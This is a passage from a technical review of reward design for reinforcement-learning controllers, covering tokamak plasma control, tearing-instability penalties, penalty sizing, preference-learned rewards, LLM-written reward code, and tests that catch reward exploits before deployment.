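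*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which tolerates missing sensors and follows changing targets. In each training episode, the program disabled each magnetic sensor with a probability of 30%. The target switched among 120 shapes from past experiments every quarter of a second. An episode ended early if the boundary error rose more than 8 cm above its starting value.

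Sorokin and colleagues then simulated DIII-D without the 33 of its 114 sensors that were out of service on the real machine. The policy's average boundary error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained specifically for that set of sensors. A policy trained with only 10% of sensors disabled had an error of 5.4 cm. Training with 50% disabled lowered the error to 3.9 cm, but the plasma lost its X-point for some shapes.

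The next table compares the policy with DIII-D's conventional controller. Each cell gives the boundary error, then the X-point error. Neither controller trained in the simulator.

| Target | RL, simulator | Conventional, simulator | RL, DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape | 4.5 / 2.8 cm | 1.9 / 1.0 cm | 3.4 / 6.9 cm |
| X-point at 1.36 m | 3.4 / 2.5 cm | 2.7 / 1.4 cm | 2.6 / 2.8 cm |
| X-point at 1.31 m | 3.7 / 2.6 cm | 2.7 / 2.8 cm | 3.2 / 4.2 cm |

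The conventional controller was generally more accurate, though engineers had tuned it for this type of plasma. The reason to use RL here is that it tolerates missing sensors.

The fixed shape on DIII-D is also a real example of the side effect. Its errors correspond to scores of 0.44 for the boundary and 0.15 for the X-point, which combine into a reward of 0.20. Under the published formula, a perfect boundary with the same X-point error would have lowered the reward to 0.16.

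### A bonus for leaving the easy state

Even a sensible combination of scores can reward a policy for staying where it is. Before a plasma has an X-point, it rests against the vessel wall. Forming an X-point means losing that support, which makes the step hard to learn. On one TCV task, training reached about 80 of 100 points without forming an X-point and then stayed there for a long time. Tracey and colleagues sped up learning by starting some simulations in the middle of the task, which cut the time to reach 96 points from 40 hours to about 10.

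In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) changed the reward instead. Their policy controls a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, from a small early plasma to a larger one with two X-points. At each step, the policy receives at most 1 from a smooth minimum of the scores, plus an extra 1 once the plasma has detached from the wall.

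The bonus alone is as large as the highest reward the policy can earn per step while the plasma touches the wall, so detaching is worthwhile even if the other scores then drop sharply, as long as the episode continues. Touching the wall again ends the episode, so the policy can't earn the bonus and then return to the easier state. The bonus also led the policy to stretch the plasma much more than its targets required around the moment of detachment.

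In 1,024 simulated tests, the policy formed the X-points in 86% of cases and held them for more than half a second in 67%, but only 58% still had them at the end. Adishchev and colleagues count every test in which the X-points formed as a success. Forming them triggers the bonus, but an operator would care more about whether they were still there at the end. Most failures occurred at high target currents, which may be physically impossible to reach without extra heating.

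### Penalizing a predicted instability

A plasma in the right place can still disrupt because of a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines inside it break and reconnect. This forms "islands" through which heat escapes. An island that stops rotating and locks to the wall often causes a disruption. High pressure produces more fusion, but it also tends to cause tearing.

Seo and colleagues trained a policy to keep the pressure high without triggering the instability on DIII-D. It adjusts the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the upper part of the plasma. Another neural network, trained on past shots, predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds ahead and a "tearability" score between 0 and 1. The reward is

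R = β_N if T < k,
R = k − T otherwise,

where β_N is the predicted pressure on a standard scale, T is the predicted tearability and k is a threshold.

Most of the penalty for crossing the threshold is the loss of the pressure reward. At β_N = 2 and k = 0.5, the reward drops from 2 to 0 when T reaches the threshold and can fall by only another 0.5 after that. The negative part mainly steers training toward lower tearability, by scoring 0.6 higher than 0.9. Below the threshold, T has no effect on the reward, so the reward does not encourage the policy to keep a safety margin.

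The threshold therefore works much like a limit, and its value decides how cautious the policy is. Seo and colleagues tried three values on the real machine:

| Shot | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, target pressure 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, target pressure 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | RL, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
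| 193280 | RL, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
| 193281 | RL, k = 0.7 | Stable to the same point, with tearability around 0.7 |

The policy with k = 0.5 also achieved more pressure over the whole shot than the stable conventional controller. With k = 0.7, the policy raised the pressure more aggressively early on and then couldn't bring the tearability back down.

Only the most cautious policy lost the plasma. It kept tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds into the shot, often by reducing the beam power. When the predicted risk rose, it called for a further reduction, but a separate rule set a minimum power to keep the plasma from falling into a state with poorer confinement. The simulated training had not included that minimum. A larger penalty for tearability would not have helped, because the policy was already calling for less power. The obvious fix is to include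 the minimum in training, so that the policy learns to use the plasma's shape or to act earlier.

Seo and colleagues report that all but one shot disrupted before they began using RL control, and only two disrupted afterward. The second of these two, shot 193282, failed after an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current. The result is encouraging, but the comparison is not fair because there were few shots and the earlier group includes some in which tearing began before the RL policy could take over.

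### Relying on a learned predictor

Training never exposed the policy to a disruption. Seo and colleagues write that the program picked a plasma state from past data, let the policy choose an action and scored the prediction for 25 milliseconds later. This avoids long chains of predictions, in which small errors build up. But it also means the reward excludes the rest of the shot, which a disruption would destroy.

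The tearability score is not an ordinary probability. If a score of 0.5 meant a 50% chance of tearing in each 25-millisecond interval, a plasma held at that level would have only a 0.1% chance of lasting a quarter of a second. Yet in shot 193280, the score stayed just below 0.5 until the end. The right threshold therefore has to be found by experiment, and three shots with different thresholds provide little evidence for choosing one.

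Measurement errors also affect the score. Changing the measured electron density by 10% shifted the score by about 20% on average, and a similar temperature error shifted it by about 10%. Such a shift could determine whether a policy operating just below its threshold reacts.

In a test on 1,000 past plasma states, the policy reduced the tearability in 98.6% of the unstable ones. But the network that provided the training reward also calculated the tearability in this test, so the result shows that training worked without showing that the network's predictions were right. Shot 193280 on DIII-D gives better evidence, because the magnetic sensors detected no large tearing instability.

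Learned models are attractive despite these problems because they are fast. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, trained a complete simulator on 832 past shots from a Chinese tokamak. Training a shape controller in the simulator, with another smooth-maximum reward, took 22 minutes. The controller then ran on the real machine for 400 milliseconds. However, a version of the simulator trained only on plasma currents up to 600 kA mispredicted the current in a 700 kA shot by 153 kA. Adding a few such shots to the training data cut the average error by about 90%.

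Later work on tearing at DIII-D has used learned predictions without a trained policy. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) combines a learned model with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. Tearing occurred in several of its shots, in one case only just before the planned shutdown. The last shot had no tearing, but there were too few shots to establish a trend.

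Rothstein, Seo and colleagues use the predicted probability of tearing as a trigger in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*. DIII-D has several microwave sources, which normally drive current in the outer part of the plasma. When the prediction crosses a source's preset threshold, the controller aims that source at the place where tearing usually starts. In the reported experiment, this prevented the instability and kept the pressure higher than in a comparable shot without the controller. If the predictor misses an approaching instability, the microwaves stay aimed elsewhere. But the method doesn't train a policy against the prediction, so no policy can learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

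## Choosing penalty sizes and testing a reward before use

Few of the studies so far calculated their penalties. More often, designers pick a value, train a policy, watch what it does and adjust the value. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 RL experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

### What trial and error produces

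Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward. Most were doctoral students, and all had either used RL in research or passed a thorough course on it. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, when it isn't hungry.

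The participants chose an algorithm and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been enough, but 97% of participants added something to it. 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

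One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 at every step, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry, at −1 per step. The values look reasonable as a ranking of situations, which is how most participants (83%) set their rewards. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

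Trial and error also fitted the rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants whose final reward worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. In one case, the agent was not hungry for a total of about 138,000 steps during training with the dropped reward, and about 1,000 with the final one.

A larger experiment compared 5,196 reward functions using a single algorithm. Their ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to their ranking at 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). The score covers all of training, so it mixes learning speed with the quality of the final policy, and the experiment used a toy grid, which may exaggerate the effect. Still, the old penalties may no longer work after an engineer changes the discount factor or the algorithm.

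### Ranking whole shifts

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions, most of which a designer can do before training. The most useful checks for choosing penalty sizes compare whole runs. The designer lists a few outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way, such as a completed drive, a car that never leaves its parking space and a crash. If the returns of these runs rank them differently, the reward function is wrong.

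If the order is right, the designer can work out how much risk the reward function tolerates. With G for the return of a run, the middle outcome is worth as much as a gamble between the best and the worst when

G(middle) = (1 − p) · G(best) + p · G(worst).

The solution for p is the break-even failure probability for whole runs. The designer compares it with the risk that people would accept.

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on RL for driving. Most of the reward functions failed the tests for shaping, ranking and risk, and on some tests all of them failed. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping rewards, such as rewards for staying near the center of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

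The same check works for the sorting cell. An eight-hour shift has 9,600 three-second steps. In a fast shift, the robot attempts a parcel at every step and drops 2% of them. In a slow shift, it lets every fourth parcel pass and drops none. In an idle shift, it does nothing. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Shift | Placed | Dropped | Return, drop penalty 10 | Return, drop penalty 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
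| Fast | 9,408 | 192 | 7,488 | 4,800 |
| Slow | 7,200 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a drop penalty of 10, the fast shift ranks first and would stay first up to a drop rate of 2.3%. If the shift supervisor would accept the fast shift only up to a drop rate of 1%, the penalty has to be 24.

The supervisor might also say that even a fast shift with 10% drops is better than an idle one, because an idle shift misses every truck. But with a drop penalty of 24, the idle shift scores higher from 4% drops upward. Lowering the penalty would make the comparison with the slow shift wrong. Adding a penalty for each unsorted parcel doesn't help either. If that penalty is 1, the drop penalty has to rise to 49 to keep the 1% limit, and the idle shift still scores higher from 4% upward.

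The two judgments conflict because the plant's loss doesn't grow in proportion to the number of unsorted parcels. To match both judgments, the reward function needs another term, worth −14,400 for an idle shift. At a discount factor of 0.99, a single penalty at the end of the shift would have no effect on early decisions, because it is thousands of steps away. The designer could instead subtract 1.5 at every step when the cell has sorted less than half of the parcels from the last five minutes. The designer can do all of this without a simulator, but needs a supervisor who is willing to answer difficult questions about drops.

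### 117 rewards for one factory floor

Ranking outcomes can show that a reward function favors the wrong policy, but not how well an algorithm will learn from it. Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues tested this in *Optimizing Production Planning and Control* (Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) by training policies with 117 reward functions for the same scheduling problem.

Wegmann and colleagues studied a scheduling problem from a manufacturer of special machinery. Before delivery, workers install and test each machine on a shop floor with 24 fields. The policy gives each machine a position and a start date. The researchers wanted short waiting times and punctual deliveries. They started with a simple reward for short waiting and changed one feature at a time.

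| Reward function | Mean waiting time | Delivered on time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the published examples | 42.3 days | 13.5% |
| First attempt | 16.3 days | 42.7% |
| Best of all | 12.8 days | 49.5% |

Step, linear and curved functions gave similar results. Adding a reward at the end of the episode made the results worse, and using only that reward made them worse still.

Strong penalties for forbidden choices were among the most harmful changes. A choice is forbidden if, for example, another machine already occupies the field or the start date is before the machine arrives. The simulator rejects such a choice and makes the policy choose again, so no penalty is needed to keep forbidden choices out of the schedule. An untrained policy probably makes many forbidden choices, and large penalties for them can obscure the small differences in reward between a short wait and a long one. Cals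 and colleagues kept their penalty for impossible choices at 0.005 for a related reason.

Raising the top of the reward range from 1 to 16 also led to worse schedules. If this change only multiplied every reward by 16, the best policy stayed the same, because it depends on the relative sizes of the rewards, but the larger values made it harder for the algorithm to learn.

The gain from the first attempt to the best function is probably somewhat inflated. Wegmann and colleagues compared all 117 functions on the same five sets of 30 orders, so the best one came out on top partly by chance. Changing one feature at a time also misses some of the 1,728 combinations that their design choices allow. The gap between the first attempt and the worst example is much larger, so avoiding a bad reward function seems more important here than finding the best one.

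### A penalty that was cheap to avoid

Penalizing control effort can work much better than penalizing forbidden choices. In simulation, Schäfer and colleagues first trained a policy for their helicopter-like rig without a penalty on control effort. The policy held the beam within 3.05 degrees of its target on average, but it did so by driving the motors from one extreme to the other, at an average of 21.47 V out of a possible 24 V, which would wear out real motors.

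They then subtracted 0.25 times the standard deviation of the voltage over the last second, with the voltage rescaled from −1 to 1. The average voltage fell to 4.29 V, while the average error barely changed, at 3.08 degrees. Trained from scratch on the real rig, the policy reached an error of 3.58 degrees at 3.85 V after 200,000 steps, or about five and a half hours.

This was a heavy penalty. Switching constantly between the extreme voltages gives a standard deviation of about 1 and therefore a penalty of 0.25 per step. If the reward measures angles in radians, that is as large as the penalty for an error of 14 degrees. It did no harm because gentle voltages hold the beam just as well, so control could be made smoother with almost no loss of performance. A penalty like this needs little tuning, although Schäfer and colleagues tested only one weight.

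Voltage alone would have been a misleading measure of success. The study's lowest average voltage, 2.81 V, came from the original setup without any of the improvements. Its policy did very little, so it missed the target by 6.88 degrees on average.

### When a violation cancels other penalties

A penalty can have the right size and still lose its effect because of another part of the training method. For example, the method of Chane-Sane and colleagues multiplies every reward from a violation onward by 1 − δ, where δ is larger for larger violations. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) points out that this factor also shrinks ordinary penalties, so a violation weakens the deterrent against wasted energy or jerky movement.

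Suppose a robot can move either gently or violently enough to exceed a torque limit with δ = 0.5. The violent movement makes slightly more progress but uses more energy.

| | Gentle | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for progress | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Energy penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total without the limit | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Total with the limit | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Enforcing the limit makes the violent movement score better than the gentle one, the opposite of what the limit is for and of how the two rank without it. The effect on later steps is even larger, because the violation also halves every later penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99, moving gently forever gives a return of −40, while one violent movement followed by gentle ones gives about −20.

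Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues recommend keeping every reward positive by replacing each penalty with a bonus that is highest when the unwanted quantity is zero and falls toward zero as the quantity grows. In the example, the bonus could simply be 1 minus the energy penalty. The gentle movement then has a reward of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The violent one has a reward of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which the limit reduces to 0.2. Moving gently forever now gives 60, and one violation cuts that to about 30.

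The formula does not fully support their claim that a violation is doubly rewarded whenever the reward contains a penalty. If the total is positive, the factor shrinks the reward for progress in the same proportion as the penalty, so a violation still lowers the return. A violation raises the return only when penalties outweigh rewards, which is common early in training. The remedy, a bonus for low energy use, removes the incentive to break the limit. But the bonus also shrinks after a violation, so it does not restore the incentive to save energy afterwards.

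In the paper, a simulated four-legged robot with an arm was trained only with positive rewards and broke none of its strictest limits in 5,000 test episodes. The paper reports no comparison run with ordinary penalties, so the evidence for the remedy is the algebraic argument.

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) describes another way such limits become less effective. The training program divides each violation by roughly the largest one seen for that limit. A simulated spacecraft has to approach a piece of debris at about 0.1 m/s, then stay below 0.01 m/s while its arms grip the debris. If one limit of 0.01 m/s covers the whole task, the approach produces violations of about 0.09 m/s. A drift of 0.01 m/s above the limit during the grip is small by comparison, so δ is only about 0.03.

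The remedy is to use a loose limit throughout and a separate tight one only during contact. The same drift then gives a δ of about 0.5. Doubling the highest δ the limit can produce, from 0.25 to 0.5, accounts for part of that increase, but most comes from the separate scale. An assembly robot that moves quickly toward a part and then has to press gently would need the same two limits.

### Rewards learned from an expert's choices

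Some goals for a plant are hard to put into a formula, even for people who can recognize a good run. In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) had a process expert compare short recordings of a simulated penicillin reactor. The controller sets the feed rate and must keep the concentration of microorganisms below a limit so that they get enough oxygen.

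A neural network learns a reward from these comparisons. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of its rewards over two recordings, it predicts that the expert will prefer the first with probability

e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂).

A difference of 1 between the sums corresponds to a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the expert's choices, and RL then uses the network's output as the reward.

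The expert did not judge all 2,133 comparisons in the data set. Gerold and colleagues noticed that the expert followed certain rules, such as rejecting any recording that broke the limit, and programmed these rules to label clear cases automatically. Much of the learned reward may therefore come from hand-written rules. The expert's judgment mattered most when one recording had more penicillin and the other had more microorganisms, which would produce more penicillin later.

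They used the learned reward to improve a neural network that imitated an MPC controller rather poorly. They also tried a hand-written reward, which increased with penicillin production and penalized violations with a weight of 20, and a combination of the learned and hand-written rewards. The table shows the best policy for each method, tested from 100 starting conditions. The return includes penicillin and smooth control but not violations.

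| Controller | Average return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 116.2 | 0 |
| Imitation of MPC, before improvement | 96.4 | 3 |
| Hand-written reward | 108.9 | 0 |
| Preferences, 10-minute recordings | 106.8 | 0 |
| Hand-written reward plus preferences | 110.1 | 0 |
| Preferences, 20-minute recordings | 111.5 | 283 |
| Preferences, mixed lengths | 108.4 | 0 |
| Preferences without a reward model | 112.2 | 1,857 |

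The differences between the first three rewards are too small to choose between them. Averaged over the three best runs, the hand-written reward scored 106.3, preferences 105.6 and the combination 105.1. The paper presents the combination as the best of the three, but that ranking depends on a single run out of 25.

The length of the recordings had a clearer effect. The expert rejects a whole recording for one violation, so the good moments in it also lose value, and the network learns only roughly where the limit is. Five-minute recordings helped it learn the limit more precisely, but they were too short to show the benefit of growing more microorganisms first, and the best return fell to 101.7. Twenty-minute recordings showed that benefit, but the network learned the limit less precisely. A mixture of lengths gave three policies with returns above 108 and no violations.

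The method in the last row of the table skips the reward and moves the policy's actions directly toward those in the preferred recordings. Its policy settled slightly above the limit. The violations were small, but if the count refers to steps, they occurred in about 12% of steps. A limit that engineers can write down should probably stay in the formula or in a separate constraint, with preferences covering the rest.

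Preference comparisons helped with one fault that the hand-written reward didn't address. Too much feed slows the microorganisms' growth, and some policies got stuck overfeeding them. Gerold and colleagues added recordings of these policies to the comparisons, and the learned reward then gave overfeeding a low score. But someone had to notice the problem first, and MPC still outperformed every learned policy.

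### Reward code written by language models

Language models can automate the trial and error. The best-known early system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). It gives GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a description of the task, and GPT-4 writes several reward functions in code. The system trains a policy with each one, measures how well the policy does the task, and returns the results to GPT-4, which writes improved versions. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

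A person still has to define the measure of success that Eureka uses to select rewards. If that measure counts placed parcels and ignores drops, the search will favor rewards that lead robots to handle parcels carelessly. Eureka also selects rewards that work with one algorithm and its settings. Participants in the grid experiment did the same, and ended up with rewards that failed with other algorithms or settings. Booth and colleagues raise this concern about automated reward search in general and suggest searching for the reward and the algorithm's settings together.

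Machine-written rewards are at least as easy to check as hand-written ones, because they are ordinary code. An engineer can compute the returns of a fast, a slow and an idle shift in the same way for both. The results in simulation don't show how a machine-written reward would perform on plant equipment, because the search also exploits the simulator's errors.

### Tests before the policy takes control

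The easiest test is to write a few short policies that exploit the reward without doing the task. For the sorting cell, one could stand still, another could jam the line at once, and a third could lift a parcel and put it back until time runs out. The engineer runs them in the simulator with the discount factor and termination rules planned for training, and compares their returns with that of a simple script that sorts parcels as intended. If any of these policies earns a higher return than the script, training would probably find it too.

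Running the reward code can reveal a wrong sign or a missing lower limit that nobody noticed in the formula. Wegmann and colleagues describe a method by Jaensch and colleagues (2022) that develops a reward like software, in small steps that each have to pass test cases.

Scripts catch only the cheats that someone thought of, and some are easy to miss. The debris-catching spacecraft was rewarded for reducing its distance to the debris, which it could do by reaching out and pulling the debris toward itself without a proper grip. Its designers anticipated this and disabled the arms while the spacecraft was at a distance from the debris, instead of relying on a penalty, because random exploration might find the trick before anything better.

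A program can calculate the best policy exactly for a small enough version of the task. Booth and colleagues did this for all 12 layouts of their grid and found the reward functions that worked only in the easy layouts this way. A sorting cell with one parcel and a few positions would also be small enough.

During training, the engineer should record the outcomes that matter to the plant separately from the reward. For a sorting line, these are parcels placed, drops, jams, minutes of standstill and energy used. Knox and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the return with and without shaping rewards. Ideally, some of the outcome measurements come from sensors that the reward doesn't use, because a policy that has learned to fool the camera will also look good in any statistic based on that camera.

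Engineers can also use these records to compare different weights. They can't use returns for this, because each weight changes the scale. A reasonable test is to train policies at a tenth, a third, three times and ten times the chosen penalty, with several random starts for each, and to repeat part of this with another discount factor. If drops and throughput barely change, the exact value isn't critical. If they change sharply, the engineer should choose a value well inside the acceptable range, even if one near the edge scores slightly better. In Chen and colleagues' study, the comfort weight that was best on the training buildings did worse than a hard limit on new ones. The engineer should therefore test the final choice on data not used for tuning.

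Before the policy controls real equipment, it can make recommendations that operators accept or reject, as at the distillation column in Yokkaichi. This tests its proposals on real sensor readings at little risk. It is a weaker test of direct control, because the operators keep the plant in familiar conditions and so prevent the slow drift toward a limit that the policy might cause on its own. A short trial of direct control, with fixed limits and a fallback controller, has to follow.

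The rejected recommendations can also help improve the reward. If an operator rejects a recommendation that the reward function scores highly, either the recommendation is a better way to run the plant or the reward function leaves out a drawback that the operator knows about.
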